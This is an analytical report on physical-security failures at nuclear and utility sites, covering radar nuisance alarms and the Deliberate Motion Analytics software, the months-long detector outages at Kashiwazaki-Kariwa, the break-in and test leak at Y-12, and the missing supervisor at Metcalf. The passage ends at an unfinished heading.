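Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce nuisance alarms, but more intruders would go undetected. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) illustrates the appeal with a radar screen from a brief, light rain shower, which displays about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. Sites set sensitivity high to catch stealthy intruders, whom a less sensitive sensor would miss first. Russell estimates that someone crawling on their belly reflects about a third as much radar energy as someone on hands and knees. The table above suggests that the trade is a poor one. If halving the nuisance alarms lowered detection from 95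 to 80 percent, the number of missed intruders would quadruple, and operators would still see more than 100,000 harmless alarms for each real one.

Combining two kinds of sensor can help, depending on the rule that connects them. Suppose each sensor detects 95 percent of intruders and they fail independently. If either one can raise the alarm, the pair detects 99.75 percent and an intruder has to defeat both at once, but the operator gets nuisance alarms from both. If both have to trip, most nuisance alarms disappear, but detection falls to about 90 percent and an intruder has to defeat only one sensor.

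Newer software is designed to avoid this choice. Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia developed with the company Management Sciences, combines signals from sensors such as radar, laser scanners and thermal cameras into tracks. It raises an alarm only when a track shows purposeful movement towards the site, and it varies how much agreement it requires between the sensors. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, April 2026) reports that a DMA system detected 35 out of 35 walkers and did equally well with runners, hands-and-knees crawlers and belly crawlers. Thirty-five successes in a row give 95 percent confidence that the true detection rate is at least 92 percent, slightly above the NRC's standard.

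The evidence on nuisance alarms is thinner. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) reported no nuisance alarms from weather and fewer than one a day from birds in an earlier test. The 2026 figures for ground intruders come with a collection period of only 28 hours. Even if there were no alarms in that time, the long-run rate could still be two and a half a day, and so short a period could not show how the system behaves in a winter storm. The NRC suggests collecting data for a year after installing a new system.

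In 95 drone flights, DMA increased detections and reduced nuisance alarms. One radar alone detected 54 percent of the drones and produced 509 nuisance alarms a day. When DMA combined it with a radio detector, detection rose to 67 percent and nuisance alarms fell to four a day. An operator would find four alarms a day far easier to take seriously, but the system still missed a third of the drones. The best combination of sensors missed 12 percent.

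None of these tests is really independent, since Sandia helped invent the algorithm. The most important open question is whether someone who knows how DMA works could fool it, perhaps by wandering like an animal or moving only when the wind blows. After a 2024 briefing, the NRC asked for a study of this kind of weakness. Russell planned to invite NRC specialists and other outsiders to try to cross a test area undetected. In April 2026, Sandia expected to finish the work that June. Much of the result may never become public, because the plan was to restrict the report and possibly classify any weaknesses it described.

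The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls the agency's own guide to perimeter alarms technically out of date and says it does not account for new technologies. In *Topical Report for DMA*, Horowitz (2026) concludes that nuclear plants could use DMA, but only after performance testing and with several exemptions from existing rules, particularly if they also remove a fence. He also says a single act might disable a sensor, which matters more if that sensor covers ground that a traditional perimeter would split into many separate zones.

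Some cheaper changes don't involve the sensors. Speed and colleagues argue that making operators clear every alarm may harm detection. They watched the developer of one alarm screen try to follow the official procedure, classifying each alarm through a series of menus, and a rapid burst of alarms quickly overwhelmed him. Dropping the requirement altogether would be risky, because someone still has to check the alarms. A more modest change would be to send a guard whenever the same zone trips twice within half an hour. In the fifty-zone example, this rule would cause roughly one wasted trip a day, and more in bad weather. At Metcalf, it would have sent a guard to the fence by 02:18. It would miss an intruder who set off only one alarm.

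Sites could also use unannounced tests to make real-looking alarms more common. Under one NRC-approved schedule that Horowitz describes, staff test every zone once a week. At a site with fifty zones and 350 nuisance alarms a week, operators would then see a person on screen in about one alarm in eight. That is close to the rate in Layman and Roden's harder condition, where 14 percent of alarms were real and people still caught most of the real ones. But operators might learn to assume that anyone at the fence is a tester.

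Better upkeep is the only one of these remedies that cuts harmless alarms without giving intruders a new opening, except while a sensor is out of service for maintenance. It can't stop rain or foxes from setting off alarms, but a good part of the harmless alarms at both Metcalf and Y-12 seems to have come from equipment that could have been repaired or replaced. Upkeep also competes with other work for technicians' time. Yadav, Prescott and colleagues write in *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (2019) that nuclear plants with stretched maintenance crews may switch off a noisy sensor until someone can repair it, and post a guard in its place.

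## Broken detectors and stopgaps that become permanent

Switching off a noisy sensor and posting a guard in its place is reasonable for a few days, but it becomes a problem if nobody ever has to switch the sensor back on. Inquiries keep finding that staff knew a piece of security equipment was broken and accepted a substitute for it, with no deadline for the repair. A target that can slip without anyone having to explain why does not count as a deadline. The camera at Y-12 that was out for six months fits this pattern.

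Repair deadlines don't help with faults that nobody has noticed, but better testing can find them. In January 2023, inspectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa watched a test of newly installed detectors. Some of them picked up movement but sent no signal to the guards' control room, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's inspection report, *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社柏崎刈羽原子力発電所に対する追加検査の結果の報告* (2023).

When a detector fails and a guard watches the gap, a well-run temporary measure can look just like a bad one on the first day. In the well-run one, a named manager has to repair the detector by a set date, or ask someone more senior for more time. It can still turn into a bad one without anyone deciding that it should, if the date passes and the manager does neither.

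### Fifteen locations, eleven months

On 27 January 2021, TEPCO told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority that a contractor had accidentally damaged an intrusion detector at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and that a substitute was in place. The regulator told TEPCO to report any other detectors that were out of order, and there were many. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所に関する規制対応について* (2021), a set of explanatory slides, says that the plant might have been unable to detect intruders at multiple locations since March 2020. The longest outage lasted about 11 months. Inspectors found no sign of an intrusion, but the broken detectors would not have recorded one.

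TEPCO reported 12 faulty locations on 12 February and three more over the following week, bringing the total to 15, according to World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart*. Reports that give 12 and 15 therefore don't conflict. The Japan Times also mentions 10, which counts only the locations where the regulator judged the substitutes insufficient. The regulator's public summary refers only to "multiple locations". Outsiders can't check the figures, because the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失事案に係るＳＥＲＰ予備会合の結果について* (2021) marks the detailed assessment as not public.

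TEPCO told the regulator on 5 March that it had repaired everything. Detectors that had been broken for most of a year were therefore working again within about five weeks of the regulator's first question. Some of those repairs may already have been ordered, but the speed suggests that the work was not especially difficult.

### Why nobody hurried

TEPCO interviewed the plant's physical protection group, the office staff responsible for security. Most said they saw no need to repair a detector promptly if a substitute was in place. The law required prompt repair, but the group did not properly understand this, and the plant had no rule defining "prompt."

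The substitute was usually a camera that guards watched in place of the detector. No document explained how to do this, so staff passed the method on by word of mouth. Managers approved the practice without observing it. One said he had thought camera surveillance was sufficient if it was available, and another said he had never seen it done.

From around early 2019, as more detectors failed and the gaps spread across several screens, some of TEPCO's guards doubted that anyone was monitoring the gaps correctly. TEPCO admits that the protection group did not listen to their questions. The regulator went further and said the guards knew that the substitutes did not work. In both accounts, the guards understood the problem better than the people who had approved the arrangement.

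The Nuclear Regulation Authority also found that the people watching the screens had other duties, and that the plant did not add watchers when more detectors failed. In that situation, other Japanese nuclear plants added watchers and relieved them of other duties.

Ordinary office procedure slowed the repairs further. One person told inspectors that staff could not order repair work until a monthly budget meeting, so if a detector failed the day after a meeting, they might not order its repair for four weeks. Another said that equipment at the entry gates got priority because its failures caused queues. That priority is understandable, since a failed fence detector inconveniences only the guard who has to watch another screen.

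Staff also assumed the regulator was satisfied, because it made no particular response to their reports. They told it about each failure and the substitute they were using by email or fax, and sent a written summary of all faults every month. This was a poor inference, since the regulator might have had many other reasons for not responding, and it is also a convenient explanation for TEPCO to offer. Still, if the reports were as complete as TEPCO says, the regulator had enough information to notice that some detectors had been out for months.

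The regulator had also given some warning. In the fiscal year that began in April 2019, TEPCO staff heard at a meeting between the regulator and nuclear operators that inappropriate substitute measures, such as posting obviously too few guards, were not acceptable. Head office passed the remarks on to the security managers at each plant. Nobody reported them to the head of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as an important issue, because the security managers all believed that their own substitute measures were fine.

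### Warnings that did not shorten the repairs

Repairs taking more than three days began to appear at the plant in fiscal 2016, and those taking more than 30 days became more common from fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2015, staff from TEPCO's other plants had already told their colleagues at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that its repairs were taking too long. A member of the protection group replied that the plant had started stocking spare parts. The visitors assumed the substitutes for broken detectors were working and did not examine them.

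TEPCO's internal auditors recorded the slow repairs in fiscal 2017, but the plant could follow all their recommendations without repairing detectors any faster. The next year's audit did not track how long repairs took.

Routine reporting did no better. A regular meeting on security faults covered the repair schedule for each one but not whether anyone had finished the repair. The annual report to the head of the plant showed how many days each fault had been open, but it came with many other documents and did not say whether he needed to act. TEPCO's president received a security report about once a year, and it did not mention the equipment.

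Secrecy made this worse. The plant logged security faults in a separate system that only a small group could open, so engineers elsewhere in the plant, who regularly dealt with broken equipment, never saw how long these repairs were taking. The president told inspectors he had taken little interest in the details because he thought they were confidential.

There was even an alert for repairs that passed 30 days, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority found that only a handful of people used it and that company rules did not mention it. The regulator thought that this and two other informal procedures might have prevented the affair if they had worked properly. That seems plausible, but only if the alert had gone to someone obliged to act on it, because the people who already knew about the faults did not find 30 days alarming.

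### TEPCO's three plants

TEPCO compared the detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with those at its two Fukushima plants, which repaired failures promptly. The same contractor, Japan Nuclear Security System, maintained the equipment at all three plants. In the table, the number of detectors and the two failure figures are relative to Fukushima Daini, because TEPCO did not publish the actual numbers.

| Fiscal 2020 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini |
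|---|---|---|---|
| Age of equipment | About 15 years | About 7 years | About 10 years |
| Number of detectors | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1 |
| Failures | 2.62 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Failures per detector | 1.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Contractor's local engineers | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Spare parts | Few | Many | Many |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had the most failures and the fewest engineers, with at least four times as many failures per engineer as either Fukushima plant. Spare parts were still scarce five years after the plant said it had begun to stock them. The contractor's team had recently shrunk as part of a change in TEPCO's contracts.

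The comparison is good evidence that slow repairs were not inevitable for this company or this contractor. The regulator surveyed every Japanese nuclear operator and also concluded that the problem was specific to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But three plants are far too few to show which difference mattered most. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had older equipment, fewer engineers and fewer spares, and TEPCO says that snow damages its detectors too.

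Between April and September 2021, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restored every failed detector within one day. TEPCO was still drawing up its plan to replace ageing equipment, so most of the detectors were probably about as old as before. This suggests that age explains how many detectors failed better than it explains how long repairs took. However, those months had no snow, and the plant knew that inspectors were watching.

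### What a month's delay does to a perimeter

Suppose a perimeter has ten zones with one detector each, and each detector works for 200 days on average before it fails. If a repair takes one day, each detector works 200 days out of every 201, or 99.5 percent of the time. If the detectors fail independently, all ten are working about 95 percent of the time (0.995 to the tenth power). If a repair takes 30 days, each detector works 87 percent of the time, and all ten are working only about 25 percent of the time.

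| Repair time | All ten zones working | Two or more zones out at once | Guard-hours a year to cover the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 0.1% | 440 |
| 7 days | 71% | 4% | 3,000 |
| 30 days | 25% | 38% | 11,400 |

The last column assumes that one guard watches each dead zone around the clock. The 200-day figure is invented because TEPCO has not published its failure rates.

The risk from dead zones depends on what an intruder knows. If repairs take 30 days, someone who picks a zone at random has a 13 percent chance of crossing a dead one. Someone who can find out which detectors are broken, perhaps from an employee, has a gap to use 75 percent of the time.

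Buying more reliable detectors is a hard way to make up for slow repairs. To have all ten zones working at once 95 percent of the time with 30-day repairs, the site would need detectors that last 6,000 days on average, or more than 16 years.

Real failures aren't fully independent, because a snowstorm or a power fault can knock out several detectors together. If failures cluster, the perimeter is complete more often than the table suggests, but when it does have gaps, it has more of them. Repairs are also likely to take longest then, since the same few engineers have to deal with every zone.

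### The "red" rating and what followed

On 16 March 2021, the regulator provisionally rated the failures "red", the worst of four grades, which indicates a large effect on a plant's ability to protect its nuclear material. The regulator had never given that rating before, according to The Japan Times. TEPCO did not object, and the rating became final a week later. The regulator also moved the plant to the fourth of its five inspection categories, for serious or long-lasting deterioration.

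The Nuclear Regulation Authority then ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel. In a press conference transcript, *原子力規制委員会記者会見録* (2021), the regulator's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, denied that this was a penalty. He said that nobody could yet be sure the plant's protection had not weakened, so TEPCO had to strengthen it. The detectors were already working by then, so the order rested on doubts about the people running them.

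The order took effect on 14 April and stopped TEPCO from loading fuel into the reactor it hoped to restart first. World Nuclear News reported that restarting two reactors would add an estimated 100 billion yen ($916 million) a year to TEPCO's earnings. The ban may not have been the only obstacle to a restart, but the possible loss was far larger than the cost of repairing some fence detectors. TEPCO also set aside about 58 billion yen for extra security.

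Inspectors had expected to spend about 2,000 hours on the case but spent 4,268. According to JAIF, an industry association, the regulator's new chairman said in March 2023 that lifting the order would be quite difficult, and problems with detectors were still on the list. By May, the regulator was satisfied on 23 of the 27 points it was checking. One of the other four was monitoring in bad weather. TEPCO had missed its target of cutting unwanted alarms to a tenth of their 2018 level by that March.

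TEPCO moved some sensors off fences that shook in the wind and replaced others that sea waves kept setting off. It also added repair deadlines, set in days, to its security manual. Inspectors checked a sample of repairs and found that the plant had met the deadlines except where the pandemic had delayed parts. In December 2023 the regulator concluded that TEPCO had corrected the problems, and later that month it lifted the order.

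Detectors at the plant still break, as they do everywhere. TEPCO now publishes short lists of security faults. *核物質防護に関する不適合情報* (2026), the list from February 2026, includes a detector that staff found faulty on 30 December 2025 and had repaired by 9 February, so it was out for six weeks at most. In November 2025 TEPCO listed two more detector faults, one of them in a detector that kept going off for no reason. In another case, from early 2026, a small animal had gnawed the equipment. TEPCO says substitute measures maintained detection each time.

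The lists give the date staff found each fault but not the date they repaired it. In August 2026, TEPCO listed a detector that had failed in July 2025. The plant may have repaired it the day after it failed and taken a year to finish the paperwork, or the detector may have stayed broken for most of that year. Slow repairs were the problem before 2021, and a reader can't tell from these lists whether the problem has returned.

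### When a substitute is good enough

Every site needs compensatory measures, because equipment fails and technicians have to switch sensors off for maintenance. A nuclear plant can't remove its fuel each time a detector breaks. If the rules allowed no substitutes, managers would be tempted to put off maintenance or keep quiet about faults.

People can do better than the equipment for a while. Heavy snow can set off so many alarms that detectors are little use, so in TEPCO's 2023 drills the plant posted guards along the affected stretches of fence. When the simulated wind became too dangerous for the guards, the plant brought them indoors and relied on the detectors again. The Nuclear Regulation Authority saw no break in monitoring during the switch.

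A substitute for a broken detector is sound only if someone has tested it, ideally by sending a colleague across the dead zone unannounced to see whether the guard notices. With such a test, managers at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could have learned in an afternoon what their guards had suspected for two years. The method should also be in writing, so that guards on every shift do the same thing.

Watchers need to have no other duties while they watch, and they need to take turns because attention fades quickly. A site should add watchers as more zones fail. One person may be able to watch one failed zone well, but in the ten-zone example with 30-day repairs, two or more zones are out 38 percent of the time. Someone also has to review all the outages together, which Y-12's managers failed to do.

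The repair needs a deadline, and if it is missed, the problem should go to someone who can spend money without waiting for the next budget meeting. The length of the deadline is a matter of judgement, but a day is realistic for many faults if the site keeps spare parts, while a part that has to come from abroad could reasonably take weeks. If a manager wants to rely on a guard indefinitely, the site should assess and staff that as a permanent change to the perimeter.

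Paying extra guards to cover for broken detectors also gives managers a reason to repair them quickly. In the example, covering the gaps takes about 11,400 guard-hours a year if each repair takes 30 days and 440 if it takes one day, so keeping spare parts and an engineer nearby will usually cost a site less than paying extra guards during long repairs. Managers at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa did not have this incentive because the plant gave the extra screens to guards who were already on shift.

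## Contractors, cost-cutting and oversight on paper

The slow repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa followed a change in how TEPCO paid the company that maintained its detectors. The idea that hiring contractors to save money ruins security combines four separate claims: that outsourcing weakens security, that budget cuts do, that dividing responsibility does, and that clients believe their contractors' reports too readily. Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. If the main problem is that nobody checks whether guards patrol, moving them onto the government's payroll will not help much.

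### What TEPCO saved on detectors

The contractor, Japan Nuclear Security System, had leased and maintained the plant's security equipment as a package since 1984. When money grew tight after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the plant extended the leases without replacing the equipment. In 2015 TEPCO decided to phase out leasing and own the equipment, partly to save on fees. According to TEPCO, lease payments fell from about 1.34 billion yen in fiscal 2015 to about 130 million yen in fiscal 2020.

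The contractor asked the plant to treat the leases and the maintenance work as one arrangement, and warned repeatedly that maintenance might suffer if the leases ended. The plant's managers replied that the two were separate and that the contractor's dependence on lease income was a flaw in its own business. They expected to maintain standards by reviewing how the plant managed the equipment, but TEPCO later found no evidence of such a review. The contractor also raised its concerns with head office, which told it to consult the plant.

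Payments for maintenance and repairs stayed roughly level during these years, so the maintenance budget showed no cut, but the lease income had probably helped pay for engineers who could come at short notice. For fiscal 2019 the plant also scaled back its routine maintenance contract, because the manager responsible believed a substitute was acceptable while a detector was broken. The contractor cut its local team from six people to three and began sending engineers from Tokyo to deal with new faults. Plant staff then tended to wait until several detectors had failed before ordering repairs.

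TEPCO could trace the steps from the smaller contract to the longer outages, which is fairly good evidence that cost-cutting did harm. But it isn't the whole explanation, because slow repairs began to appear in fiscal 2016, three years before the team shrank. In 2018 the plant also replaced verbal repair orders with written ones at the contractor's request, which gave a short-staffed office more paperwork.

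By fiscal 2020, TEPCO's annual lease fees had fallen by about 1.2 billion yen, although it spent some of that saving on buying the equipment. It later set aside 58 billion yen for extra security, about 48 times the annual reduction in lease fees.

Outsourcing looks much less important here. The same contractor repaired detectors promptly at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, and it was also the one giving the warnings. TEPCO admits that the general manager of its nuclear division, who heard them directly, could have prevented the affair by ordering an investigation. His inaction is understandable, since the contractor was about to lose nine-tenths of its lease income and had an obvious reason to predict trouble. But the prediction was correct, and he could have found that out by asking how many detectors were out of order and for how long.

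### The missing supervisor at Metcalf

PG&E made a much smaller cut before the 2014 burglary at Metcalf. On 14 February that year it removed the post of roving supervisor, whose job included checking on guards in the field. The main reason seems to have been an unbudgeted expense. After that, the only checks on the guards were random visits by the corporate security department.

Six months later, on the night of the burglary, the guards at Metcalf did not patrol the fence, although their orders required continuous patrols. PG&E concluded that the supervisor's absence may have contributed. That seems about right, because guards who expect a visit are more likely to patrol, even if a supervisor who covered several sites might not have come to Metcalf that night. PG&E restored the supervisor's post immediately after the burglary and had created more such posts by November, so it evidently had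 the money.

Responsibility for security was also divided, even though one company owned everything. The corporate security department managed the remote control center, but the department that ran the electricity network paid for the guards at substations. Each business unit maintained the security equipment at its own sites from a budget that also covered other work. PG&E found that this had caused long delays in repairs. A manager will tend to fix worn-out electrical equipment before a dirty camera, because the electrical equipment could cut off customers if it failed.

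The same arrangement let a business unit respond to neighbours' complaints by removing some of the lights that PG&E had installed at Metcalf after the 2013 shooting. The unit failed to consult what was most likely the security department, though the name is blacked out in the published report. The thieves did not break in where the lights had been, so this decision probably mattered less than the late repairs.

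Metcalf also had many written rules. PG&E's contract required the guard company to walk each new officer around the site, have them demonstrate the procedures and complete a checklist. In May 2013 the company that staffed the control center finished general orders for the operators. PG&E had no process for verifying the operators' training and found no evidence that anyone had used the orders.

PG&E replaced both contractors and required the new guard company to be able to show, presumably, where its officers had been. It also planned to give the corporate security department control of maintenance and the money to pay for it. It kept outsourcing but intended to study the mix of employees and contractors in the control center.

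### Large budgets with gaps in them

An overall shortage of money is a poor explanation for the Y-12 break-in. Two years earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Nuclear Security* (2010) that yearly spending on guards and physical security systems across the Energy Department's nuclear sites rose by almost 60 percent after inflation between fiscal 2001 and 2008, to $862 million. Y-12's guard company reduced its patrols after several years of growth in spending, though the total may hide large differences between sites.

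Y-12's new alarm system, Argus, is a better example of how saving money can do harm. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the project met its schedule, budget and all its baseline requirements, so a manager who saw only those targets would have counted it a success. But saving money on sensors and wiring had added to the number of harmless alarms, and Y-12 had to use extra staff to make up for the system's shortcomings, at significant additional cost.

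The size of a security budget is a poor guide to whether cuts have done damage. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Metcalf and Y-12, managers saved money on the technicians, supervision or sensors that the rest of the system depended on. These savings are easy to make because they have no visible effect at first.

### Two companies at Y-12

At Y-12, B&W maintained the equipment and WSI supplied the guards, and this division of work caused trouble before the break-in. WSI raised many concerns about the new security equipment and recommended delaying parts of it. A working group from both companies picked out the issues it considered significant. B&W's project manager decided that many of these did not affect the protection of nuclear material and could wait. According to the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, he could not say exactly how many had been dealt with by the time of the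 break-in.

The guards had to rely on equipment they had no power to get fixed, which supports the claim that divided responsibility weakens security. But the division had one advantage, because WSI could complain about B&W's work from outside the company, and those complaints left a record for investigators. Inside a single company, a manager might have settled the matter more quietly.

After the break-in, NNSA put WSI under B&W. Within weeks, the two companies had leaked a knowledge test to the guards who were about to take it. It was far too soon to judge the new arrangement, but the leak suggests that the divided contracts were not the main problem.

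### The test in the patrol car

Late on 29 August 2012, an Energy Department inspector riding in a patrol car with a WSI supervisor at Y-12 noticed a written test that some of the guards were due to take the next day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traces how the test got into the car.

The inspectors had emailed the test, with its answers, to B&W and the local federal office to ask whether the questions suited Y-12. They encrypted the email and sent it only to "trusted agents", people who are supposed to keep test material secret, but did not say who else could see it. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI, who passed it to two officers. By the next day, one of them was describing it to supervisors as a revised set of job knowledge questions. He emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid, and it spread from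 there to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

Everyone at WSI who testified denied any intent to cheat. Friedman had no direct evidence to the contrary but doubted them, in part because the document's heading identified it as a test. The officer's email had also warned that guards should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". A second copy of the email was later found without those words. The officer said he had considered altering the message, decided against it and then printed the wrong version by mistake. Friedman could not tell whether this was a clerical error or a cover-up. WSI dismissed the officer.

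Even if everyone was telling the truth, a contractor was reviewing a test of its own performance. The federal security official who also received the test said it wasn't his role to comment. The inspectors explained that federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to check such a test, so they had to ask the contractors. NNSA denied that its oversight system had contributed, and blamed a contractor official for abusing the position of trusted agent. That explains how the test got out, but not why the government needed the contractor's help to write it.

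### Watching without intervening

NNSA had meanwhile asked Brigadier General Sandra Finan of the Air Force to study its security organisation. Her task force worked for 90 days, and she testified at a hearing the following March (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013). The subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, said the task force had found no clear lines of accountability and a federal organisation "incapable of performing effective security performance assessment" of its contractors. Neile Miller, by then NNSA's acting head, said she completely agreed with the report.

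Finan said most of the federal security staff were dedicated and skilled, but felt thwarted by a lack of support from managers and obstructed by some of their colleagues. This looks like a bias against criticism. People whose job is to find faults are likely to report fewer if their superiors don't want to hear about them.

Officials called the approach "eyes on, hands off", meaning that federal staff could watch the contractors but not intervene. One federal official at Y-12 told Friedman's investigators that his instructions were to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they worked. Judging only results works badly for security, though it may be sensible for a factory that has parts to deliver. Intruders are so rare that a poorly guarded site accomplishes its mission almost every day.

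Murphy blamed reforms in 2009 and 2010 that were meant to free contractors from excessive oversight. He also said government auditors had found many of the same deficiencies ten years earlier, so the reforms can't have created them all, though they may have made them worse. Representative Diana DeGette described a cycle in which NNSA reacts strongly to an incident, time passes, the sites complain about paperwork, and the rules loosen until the next incident.

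Contractors' assessments of their own performance were central to this system. Friedman (2013), in *Nuclear Security*, told Congress that NNSA had required these self-assessments since July 2007 but that they had not identified weaknesses effectively. The measures contractors tracked were also not clearly linked to those that decided their fees. He thought NNSA's heavy reliance on contractors to find their own faults might be unjustified unless federal staff did much more to check what they reported.

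Good marks on a self-assessment may be only weak evidence that a site is well guarded. Suppose one site in five is badly guarded, and self-assessments give good marks to 95 percent of the well-guarded sites and 80 percent of the badly guarded ones. Good marks then lower the chance that a site is badly guarded from 20 percent to about 17 percent. If 95 percent of the well-guarded sites but only 30 percent of the badly guarded ones passed an outside test, a pass would lower that chance to about 7 percent.

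Passing a contractor's report upward does not verify it. An official at headquarters might have thought that the contractors, the site office and NNSA's own raters all agreed about Y-12, when the site office and the raters were mostly repeating what the contractors had said.

### The case against contractors

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2015) blamed the Y-12 break-in on three American habits: trusting automated security, handing government work to private companies, and relying on audits that look rigorous but aren't. He argued that private companies put profit first and often struggle to work together. His evidence included the plan to lay off 70 guards and a change to the uranium building's design, which he said was made to save money and left the building more vulnerable. He also noted that G4S, which owned the guard company, failed to provide enough guards for the 2012 London Olympics,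 so the British government had to send 3,500 troops.

Gusterson quoted the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Y-12's guards had been cheating on performance tests for years. Much of this comes from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). In June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks. They won all four, which made the federal site manager suspicious. Investigators found that two of the participating guards had seen the simulations the day before.

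Current and former guards then described a pattern of cheating going back to the mid-1980s. Several said that managers had told guards in advance which building and wall the mock attackers would target. Others said that guards had put tape or Vaseline over the sensors on their laser gear so that nobody could "shoot" them. The investigators found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and two employees named by witnesses denied giving out secret information. Schlosser presents the claims with more confidence than the investigators did. In a separate 2005 inspection, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that some guards had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they had not received.

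Part of the company's fee depended on its performance, and it also helped plan the tests. This fits Gusterson's argument. But the alleged cheating took place under several contractors, so it can't be blamed on one company. There is also no way to tell whether government guards would have behaved better, because there were none to compare.

Gusterson's other examples of gamed audits weaken his case against contractors. They include schoolteachers who changed their pupils' test answers and managers at the Veterans Administration who faked waiting times. Most of these people worked for public bodies and had no shareholders to please. Having targets to meet seems to have been enough to make them cheat.

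Soldiers guarding military bases have made some of the same mistakes. At Camp Bastion, British forces were responsible for the fence, and the guard tower nearest the breach was empty. At Manda Bay, investigators found complacency at every level of the American command. A guard company's profits had little to do with either failure. Both bases faced armed attackers in or near a war, so they are not a fair comparison with a uranium store in Tennessee. Nobody has counted the bases that soldiers guarded well, either. Still, the two cases show that replacing contractors with government employees would not be enough to prevent such failures.

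Outsourcing probably causes some problems of its own. Contracted guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa told investigators that they were reluctant to confront TEPCO employees, who had complained about them before. This may help explain why a contracted guard let an employee through on a colleague's ID card in 2020. However, a guard TEPCO employed directly had doubts about the same man and let him through too.

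### Why the government kept its contractors

The Energy Department considered replacing contracted guards with federal ones but rejected the idea in January 2009 because it expected the change to be costly and to improve security little, if at all. It also told senators that the change would need complicated legislation and that the department could address many of the concerns while keeping contractors. GAO thought either arrangement could provide effective security if the department managed it well.

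There were good arguments for making the guards federal employees. Contracted guards can strike when their union agreement runs out, as those at the Pantex weapons plant did for 44 days in 2007, whereas federal employees cannot legally strike. Friedman counted at least 25 separate guard contracts across the department and suggested that either merging them or employing the guards directly would bring more consistent training, cheaper equipment and better careers.

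After the Y-12 break-in, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked three outside experts for advice, and the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) obtained their letters. POGO's *Experts Recommend Federalizing Guard Forces at DOE Nuclear Weapons Facilities* reports that all three recommended federal guards, but adds that one of them, Richard Meserve, felt the change might be unwarranted at that point. POGO had long campaigned for federal guards, so it is probably fairer to count only two of the three as recommending them.

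### The best-supported claim

Of the four claims, the best supported is that clients believe contractors' reports too readily. At Y-12, federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment but still rated the site highly, based on the contractors' own accounts. At Metcalf, PG&E left contractors to train the operators and patrol the fence, and did little to check that they did. Metcalf is weaker support than Y-12 because PG&E already knew from reviews after the 2013 shooting that training was a problem. It planned to finish fixing the problem by the end of 2014, but the burglary happened before then.

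The claim needs to be somewhat broader to fit Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where TEPCO dismissed its contractor's warnings and believed its own staff's assurances. A rule of distrusting contractors would have made that mistake worse. At all three sites, senior people did too little to check the security work, whether contractors or employees were doing it.

The evidence that budget cuts weaken security is nearly as good, but only for cuts to maintenance or supervision. The evidence that divided responsibility weakens security is less strong. It delayed repairs at Metcalf, but Y-12's problems continued after NNSA put one company in charge. The evidence against outsourcing is the weakest, since the same contractor did well at two of TEPCO's plants and badly at the third.

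Better checking would have exposed many of the other problems while they were still easy to fix. A supervisor who drove to Metcalf at two in the morning could have found out within minutes whether the guards were patrolling. Still, good ratings always look foolish after a break-in, and inspectors general may be inclined to see failures of oversight because their job is to find them.

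## The assumption that intruders are harmless

People rarely check something they have already decided is innocent, as when guards at Y-12 took hammering for maintenance work. This assumption can rest on any of three beliefs. A guard may believe that the person he meets means no harm. A security officer may believe that a certain kind of breach, such as a small hole in a fence, is only ever made by petty thieves. A commander may believe that nobody will mount a serious attack on the site. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others, and each takes different evidence to test.

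### A colleague's identity card

On 20 September 2020, an operator due to start work at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could not find his identity card and did not want to be late. He took a colleague's card from an unlocked locker and gave a false identity at several gates. He also had his biometric data re-registered, presumably because the system would not match him to the card. He then walked into the main control room. The plant discovered this the next day and told the regulator.

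The two guards who doubted him had noticed that he did not look like the photograph. TEPCO gives several reasons why they let him in anyway. Some card photographs were old or unclear, and the biometric check failed for somebody almost every day, so neither a poor likeness nor a failed match seemed unusual. The plant's security guidelines treated equipment faults as the only "abnormal situations" and gave guards no procedure for a suspicious person or a misused card. Some guards did not think anyone would cheat. TEPCO decided that the deepest cause was "the belief that employees cannot be an internal threat".

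The guards were right that this man was harmless, but only by luck. He worked at the plant and just wanted to get to his shift. An impostor with a stolen card would also have had a face that didn't match it, failed the biometric check and offered a plausible explanation. A real employee with a serious grudge would have looked no different at the gate either. The regulator rated the incident "white", the second-lowest of its four grades. That seems about right for an incident that did no damage but showed that a determined person could talk his way past several checkpoints.

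A phone call to the man's supervisor would probably have settled the matter in a few minutes, and at worst he would have started his shift late. The main obstacle was social, because contracted guards were already reluctant to confront TEPCO employees, and telling a man that he doesn't look like his photograph comes close to calling him a liar. A fixed rule that every mismatch leads to a phone call, no matter who the person is, makes this easier because the guard accuses nobody by making the call.

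### Scrap-metal thieves at Camp Bastion

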